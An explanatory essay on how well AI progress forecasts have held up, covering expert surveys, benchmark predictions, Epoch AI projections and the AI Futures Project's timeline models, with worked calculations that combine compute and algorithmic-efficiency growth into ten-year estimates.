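Most long-range predictions about AI have come from expert judgement, not explicit trends. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions were much like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

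Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. If people predict this in every decade, the date they give depends mostly on when they make the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

Newer surveys of AI researchers are larger, but their answers are unstable too. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The wording of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. These results are a reason to distrust dates based on judgement alone, but few of the experts extrapolated from computing power, so the results don't test that method.

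### Forecasts one to four years ahead

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to grade because they usually name a benchmark and a date. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned experienced forecasters to predict scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 7% of MATH. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% at the end of June 2022, close to the score they had expected three years later.

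In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level results in July 2025.

The participants also underestimated spending. Even the high end of their range put the most expensive training run of 2025 at about $70 million. GPT-4 had cost roughly $50 million to train in 2022, and Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute in 2025. Hardware had become cheaper by then, but a run of that size would still cost nearly $400 million.

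By the start of 2025, forecasters had seen several years of fast progress. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress.

| Quantity | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
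|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
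| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021 and 2022, and the ones for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were nearly exact. The forecast for Cybench was the least accurate, because some participants thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, and others judged the tasks too hard without extending the existing trend. On RE-Bench, some participants extended the trend past about 1.8, the highest achievable score.

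The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to triple at most, and tripling the correct figure still gives only $19 billion. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected them later, so a good one-year record is little help in choosing between long-range views.

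*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made a more ambitious forecast, in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, its creators graded their quantitative predictions and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged the results by category. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but it puts almost half the weight on computing power, the subject of 7 of them.

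If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, advances expected within ten years would take more than fifteen, though the error looks modest over one year. The scenario's creators calculated that its rapid acceleration would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 at the observed pace, or a little later if growth in computing power slowed. Many of their descriptions held up well, including the rise of impressive but unreliable coding agents. They had expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the gap was two months at most.

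### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

In September 2025, Epoch AI projected when AI systems would solve several benchmarks if trends continued. It kept only the models that had set a record, rescaled their scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 1, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores over time. The curve did not take into account the amount of compute or data used in training, so the accuracy of the projections is much weaker evidence about predicting scores from computing power than about extrapolating past scores.

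| Benchmark | Projected to be solved | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2026 | Researchers found too many faulty problems to judge |
| RE-Bench | 2027 | About 75% of the assumed maximum by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | As early as 2027 | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| Open-ended questions about biology protocols | By 2030 | Still open |

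FrontierMath was therefore close to solved a few months before the earliest projected date. Epoch AI's corrections to the problems in June 2026 could explain some of the rise, because a model can't get full marks when the answer key has errors. But they can't explain most of it, since Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the same tier in early 2026.

The result for SWE-bench Verified is less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so memorization could have raised some scores and faulty tests could have lowered others. The audit may also explain why the 2025 survey's forecast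 of 88% was too high, which had puzzled Epoch AI because earlier work suggested an error rate of only 5% to 10%.

The projections did worst on abilities that had no benchmark. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that more compute had not yet brought much improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help. It thought success before 2030 was plausible but could not say when. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI says the others could contain errors. If the main results hold up, AI gained this ability within about a year of Epoch AI's report, which had no trend from which to predict it.

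### Which forecasts were wrong, and in which direction

Forecasters have badly mispredicted inputs when they departed from the measured trend without a strong reason. Kurzweil assumed that hardware progress would accelerate, the tournament's participants assumed that spending would hardly grow, and Cotra assumed slower efficiency gains than those measured in the study she relied on. But the backtest from 2016 shows that following the latest measurements can be worse if they come from a few years of unusually fast growth. Hardware prices have been the safest input to extrapolate because their record covers many decades.

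Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low since 2021, though by 2025 the errors were smaller. The forecasts that turned out too high, such as Kurzweil's and those in *AI 2027*, came mainly from people who expected growth to accelerate. Whether forecasts are too high or too low on average therefore depends partly on whose forecasts one collects.

Forecasters have often overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A year later, a Stanford team reported that its model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. A model that recognises one disease on one kind of image does only a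 small part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals also need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2021 they provided almost none. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so he was wrong more about how quickly and widely they would be adopted than about whether the technology could work.

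The 2025 revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. AI companies can sell a chatbot to millions of people without replacing their cars or getting a medical licence. Forecasters may therefore overestimate adoption where mistakes are dangerous and underestimate it where customers can start using a product at once. Three cases are too few to establish a rule.

The order in which abilities arrived also surprised many researchers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher expected machines to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, and to succeed at the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in about 34 years. No robot on sale in 2022 could match a shop assistant at folding clothes, but AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Olympiad is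 for school students, but its problems require the same kind of original proof as the Putnam's.

The researchers' forecast for essays was more accurate. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do so a few years earlier. Their mistakes are a reason to be cautious about any forecast that ranks tasks by how hard people find them. Training data and answers that software can check have helped AI with mathematics far more than with laundry, and a chart of total computing power includes neither factor.

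### What the record can prove

Very few real ten-year forecasts are available to grade. The detailed, dated ones come largely from Kurzweil, and his 172 statements for 2009 amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests, because several depend on the same assumption about chips and tend to come true or fail together. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field.

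Even a perfect record is weak evidence that a method is reliable if the record is short. A method that is right only 37% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting three independent ten-year forecasts all right.

Vague wording makes the grades less certain. Raters' grades ranged across almost the whole scale for Kurzweil's statement that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions also affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the first half false and the second half true gave him 50% for a sentence whose only bold claim was wrong. The scores also have no agreed standard for comparison, because nobody asked ordinary people in 1999 to make the same predictions.

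People also tend to check the forecasts they remember. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analysed five famous cases, including Kurzweil's book and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that helped found the field. Predictions can become famous for being strikingly right, embarrassingly wrong or simply bold, so famous examples can't show how often ordinary forecasts succeed.

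A better record would consist of forecasts that their makers wrote down and then graded on a fixed schedule, whatever the result. For example, on 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run until 2050, and he promised to review them every year (*Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, 2019). His first ten-year results are due in 2028.

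## Combining the estimates into a ten-year forecast

The forecast growth in effective compute by December 2036 is the sum of the orders of magnitude gained from training compute and from algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030 and only better hardware adds compute afterwards, it contributes about 3.8 orders of magnitude. If fivefold growth lasts the whole decade, it contributes 7.0. Efficiency contributes 3.0, 4.8 or 10, depending on whether it doubles, triples or grows tenfold each year.

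| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fast compute growth ends in 2030 | Fast compute growth lasts until 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| 3 times | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| 10 times | 13.8 | 17.0 |

The training-compute figure already includes gains from better hardware, so adding the projected 54-fold gain in performance per dollar as a third term counts those gains twice and overstates the total by 1.7 orders of magnitude.

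The totals range from about a ten-million-fold gain to a hundred-quadrillion-fold gain. Efficiency accounts for 7.0 of the 10.2 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest, and training compute for the other 3.2. The highest total requires a single training run costing $276 trillion and tenfold efficiency gains every year for ten years. The gain could be smaller than the lowest total if spending levels off before 2030.

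### Replacing the corner cases with probabilities

Forecasters usually replace such extremes with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random thousands of times and records the totals. The same calculation works by hand with a few values for each input:

1. Choose several reversion dates (when fast growth in spending ends) and several efficiency rates, and give each a probability.
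2. For each combination, add up the orders of magnitude gained before and after the reversion date.
3. Multiply the two probabilities to get the probability of that combination.
4. Repeat the calculation for each trend-break scenario, and weight the results by the scenario's probability.
5. Sort all the totals from low to high and read off the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

The probabilities in this illustrative example are judgements. The reversion date is 2028 (35% probability), 2030 (45%) or 2032 (20%). Until then, efficiency grows by a factor of 2 (20% probability), 4 (60%) or 10 (20%) each year. Afterwards, it gains half as many orders of magnitude a year, so fourfold yearly growth becomes twofold.

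| Reversion date (December) | Efficiency starts at 2 times a year | 4 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 2030 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| 2032 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 12.9 |

In the middle cell, training compute adds 3.8 and efficiency adds 4.2 (0.6 a year for four years and 0.3 a year for six), for a total of 8.0. This cell has a probability of 45% × 60%, or 27%. Over all nine cells, the median total is 8.0 and the 80% range is 5.9 to 10.8.

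The next step is to adjust the totals for trend breaks, using the probabilities from the earlier example: 45% for no lasting break, 30% for three years of faster efficiency growth, 10% for a decade of it, and 15% for a lasting slowdown. Three years of faster growth add 1.8 to each total, a decade adds 4.2, and a lasting slowdown subtracts 2.1. A law that slowed research would probably limit training runs too, so the slowdown scenario uses only the 2028 row.

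The median stays at 8.0, but the 80% range widens to between 4.3 and 12.3. The upper end is probably too high, because an efficiency gain of 10 times a year may already include help from AI, which the acceleration scenarios then add again.

### How far compute and efficiency move together

If two uncertain quantities are independent, a high value of one often meets a low value of the other, and their sum varies less than it would if they rose and fell together. The general rule is

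variance of sum = variance of compute + variance of efficiency + 2 × covariance

with all three terms in orders of magnitude. The covariance is positive if efficiency tends to improve faster when compute grows faster.

Epoch AI notes a coincidence that suggests progress in algorithms depends on computing power. In chess programs, logic solvers and several other fields of computing, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. If the algorithms came purely from theoretical insight, there would be no obvious reason for the two contributions to match. The match makes more sense if some methods work only on fast hardware, or if researchers need a lot of computing to find out which methods work.

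In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman say that in the scenario they consider most likely, algorithmic progress depends so heavily on large experiments that it would slow to a tenth of its present pace if compute growth did. They are very unsure of this. They think extreme capabilities might follow almost as soon as AI could do the research if AI researchers could make progress without more experimental compute.

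The example above assumes a weaker link, in which efficiency growth halves once spending levels off. Even with this weaker link, the reversion date accounts for about 39% of the variance in the total before trend breaks are included, compared with 19% if efficiency added the same amount regardless of spending.

Slower growth in computing power could also speed up gains in efficiency, because a company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to use the ones it has efficiently. A forecaster who expects this should lower the covariance, which narrows the range.

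### Which inputs deserve the most attention

A *sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time and records how much the result changes. The next table shows the effect of halving each input in turn, starting from the middle cell of the example. Halving a growth rate here means halving the orders of magnitude added each year, so fivefold growth becomes 2.2-fold.

| Input halved | Total in 2036 | Change |
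|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | |
| Efficiency gain (2 times a year instead of 4, then 1.4 instead of 2) | 5.9 | −2.1 |
| Length of fast spending growth (two years instead of four) | 6.4 | −1.7 |
| Growth in training compute until 2030 (2.2 times a year instead of 5) | 6.7 | −1.4 |
| Hardware improvement after 2030 (1.22 times a year instead of 1.49) | 7.5 | −0.5 |

The forecast depends most on efficiency, and researchers' estimates of how fast it is currently improving differ by more than a factor of ten. Hardware has the longest and steadiest record but affects the forecast least. A reliable measurement of efficiency at one large laboratory would therefore improve the forecast much more than another decade of data on chip prices.

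Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to publish this kind of analysis for the influential compute-based models and to compare the models' predictions with outcomes over time. They argue that because these models increasingly shape investment, they deserve the same adversarial scrutiny as climate models.

### From effective compute to a date

To predict whether a gain of eight orders of magnitude in effective compute will let AI do a particular task, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute the task requires. That requirement has its own uncertainty, which better data on chips and budgets can't reduce.

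The table shows when effective compute would pass various requirements, which are given in orders of magnitude above the December 2026 level. The dates are based on the middle cell of the example and assume that its slower growth continues after 2036. The probabilities cover all cells and scenarios.

| Requirement above the 2026 level | Date in the middle case | Chance of reaching it by December 2036 |
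|---|---|---|
| 3 | Spring 2029 | 97% |
| 5 | Late 2030 | 85% |
| 7 | Late 2034 | 66% |
| 9 | End of 2038 | 39% |
| 11 | Early 2043 | 16% |

These requirements are within the range serious forecasters have proposed. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020, Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is about 4.3 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2026, and her evolution anchor is about 10.8 above.

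The same error in the requirement shifts the date more when growth is slower. Raising the requirement from 3 to 5 delays the date by a year and a half, while raising it from 7 to 9 delays it by more than four years. A symmetrical range of requirements therefore produces a lopsided range of dates, with a few very late ones.

Suppose a forecaster considers the five requirements in the table equally likely. The chance that effective compute passes the true requirement by December 2036 is then the average of the last column, about 61%. If the forecaster also allows a 20% chance that no amount of compute would produce the ability with methods like today's, the figure falls to 49%. A forecaster who treated 5 as the known requirement would have said 85%.

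Even that 49% is only the probability that AI will be able to do X in principle. A claim with a price limit or a reliability standard, like the one about valuation workbooks, requires more, and a claim about employment also depends on how quickly companies adopt the technology. Each of these conditions needs its own probability, estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold.

### Why published models give different dates

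The best-known models all multiply training compute by efficiency, but their central dates range from 2027 to about 2050.

| Forecast | How the forecasters set the requirement | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Comparisons with brains and evolution | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Davidson (2023) | Similar comparisons | AGI | 2040 |
| GATE (2025) | Similar comparisons | AGI | 2034 |
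| Sevilla and Edelman (2025) | Comparison with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 | AI that does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2034 to 2035 |
| AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's inputs (December 2025) | METR's time horizons | AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff | Late 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | METR's findings at Anthropic | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

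Some of the disagreement comes from the milestones, because replacing a company's programmers is a much narrower achievement than doing all cognitive work. But the dates from Davidson's model and GATE are six years apart, even though both use the same milestone, set the requirement in the same way, and let AI speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model also gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when given newer figures for compute and efficiency.

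Sevilla and Edelman expect annual growth in training compute to slow from 5-fold to between 2.5-fold and 3-fold, because training runs will stop getting longer. They still expect a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 1,000 times the size of runs in 2025. One of them calls the rest of the reasoning very crude. The jump to 2030 would be comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the remaining cognitive tasks might need a further jump about half that size, or another 100-fold increase in compute. They think developers could achieve that by 2034.

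A 100-fold increase in four years means growth of 3.2 times a year, so this forecast depends on budgets continuing to grow quickly after 2030. If compute grew only through better hardware after 2030, the same increase would take until 2042. One of the pair gives a central date of 2035, with a 90% interval of 2027 to 2045 or 2050, which allows for a delay of that size.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, extrapolates METR's time horizon instead of using the brain as a reference. Its forecasters guess how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, then estimate how much effective compute that would require. In their simulation, growth in computing power and staff slows while AI systems take over more of the research. The forecasters say that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

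Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model doesn't cover. His 80% range runs from mid-2027 to 2085. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the range extends so late partly because compute and staff grow more slowly in later years.

The choice of model has mattered as much as new evidence. The December 2025 version gave dates three to five years later than the group's previous one, mainly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months if the horizon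 doubles every four to four and a half months, as the group now assumed.

A mistake about the horizon could be much larger than that. Naam finds that popular forecasts put the 80% horizon for OpenAI's real research tasks 33 times too high, a gap of about five doublings. Closing that gap would take 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months, but a decade if compute grew only through better hardware and the horizon doubled every two years.

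By August, the group had doubts about this way of setting the requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how often that gain doubles. This method measures real work, but it relies on figures that companies rarely publish.

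The November forecast followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029.

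Others read the same report more cautiously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

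The forecasts for 2027 and those for the mid-2030s therefore differ less over chips or spending than over whether AI can keep speeding up research without a matching increase in compute. If it can, developers would reach the first milestones before spending slowed, so the reversion date hardly matters for those milestones. Otherwise, the reversion date could move the result by years.

### A test for other people's claims

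Five questions expose most of the assumptions in a ten-year claim:

1. Which growth rate does the forecaster use, and what exactly is growing?
2. Which years of data does the rate come from?
3. What would keep it going for ten years, and who would pay?
4. What evidence connects the growth to the predicted ability?
5. What happens to the result if one input is half as large?

The assumed growth rate alone can move a forecast by years. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project took the leading AI companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion, assumed it would keep growing 4.1 times a year, and found that it would reach $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031. In July 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) did a similar calculation for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualised 8,400% over five and a half months, and at that rate it would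 equal the output of the whole world in early 2028. Neither source presents its result as a likely future. If the combined revenue in the first calculation only roughly doubled each year, it would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2037.

### The test applied to a ten-billion-fold increase

Genewein and colleagues calculate a ten-billion-fold gain over the next decade. This figure covers all the world's AI hardware, not the largest training run, so it measures how much AI work the world could do. They use it to argue that today's AI abilities will become a cheap commodity, even if the best models stop improving.

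The combined rate of 10 times a year relies on records of different lengths. The hardware trend goes back six decades, while the figures for investment and efficiency cover about one decade.

The third question raises the most doubt about the ten-billion-fold figure. Investment that grows 2.5 times a year for ten years becomes about 9,500 times as large. The world is spending close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, so spending in the final year would be roughly 80 times the world's present annual output. It would pass a tenth of that output in less than three years. Physical supply is also a problem. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year.

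Genewein and colleagues partly allow for this with their million-fold figure, which assumes that investment stops growing. If investment grew for three more years before levelling off, the figure would rise to about 16 million.

On the fourth question, the evidence is good that existing work will get cheaper, but weak on what new models will be able to do. Existing work gets cheaper if the models people already use cost less to run. Genewein and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching fixed scores in reasoning, mathematics and science fell 13-fold a year on average, although they note that competition between sellers explains part of the fall. Predicting what new models will be able to do would require knowing how capability rises with effective compute, which they leave open.

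If efficiency adds half as many orders of magnitude a year, the two results change very differently. The ten-billion-fold gain shrinks to about 40-million-fold. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $71,000 in ten years, compared with just under $1,000 under the original estimate, but that is still a 14,000-fold reduction. The prediction that today's AI work will become very cheap is therefore fairly safe, except where customers need the newest models because their competitors or attackers have them.
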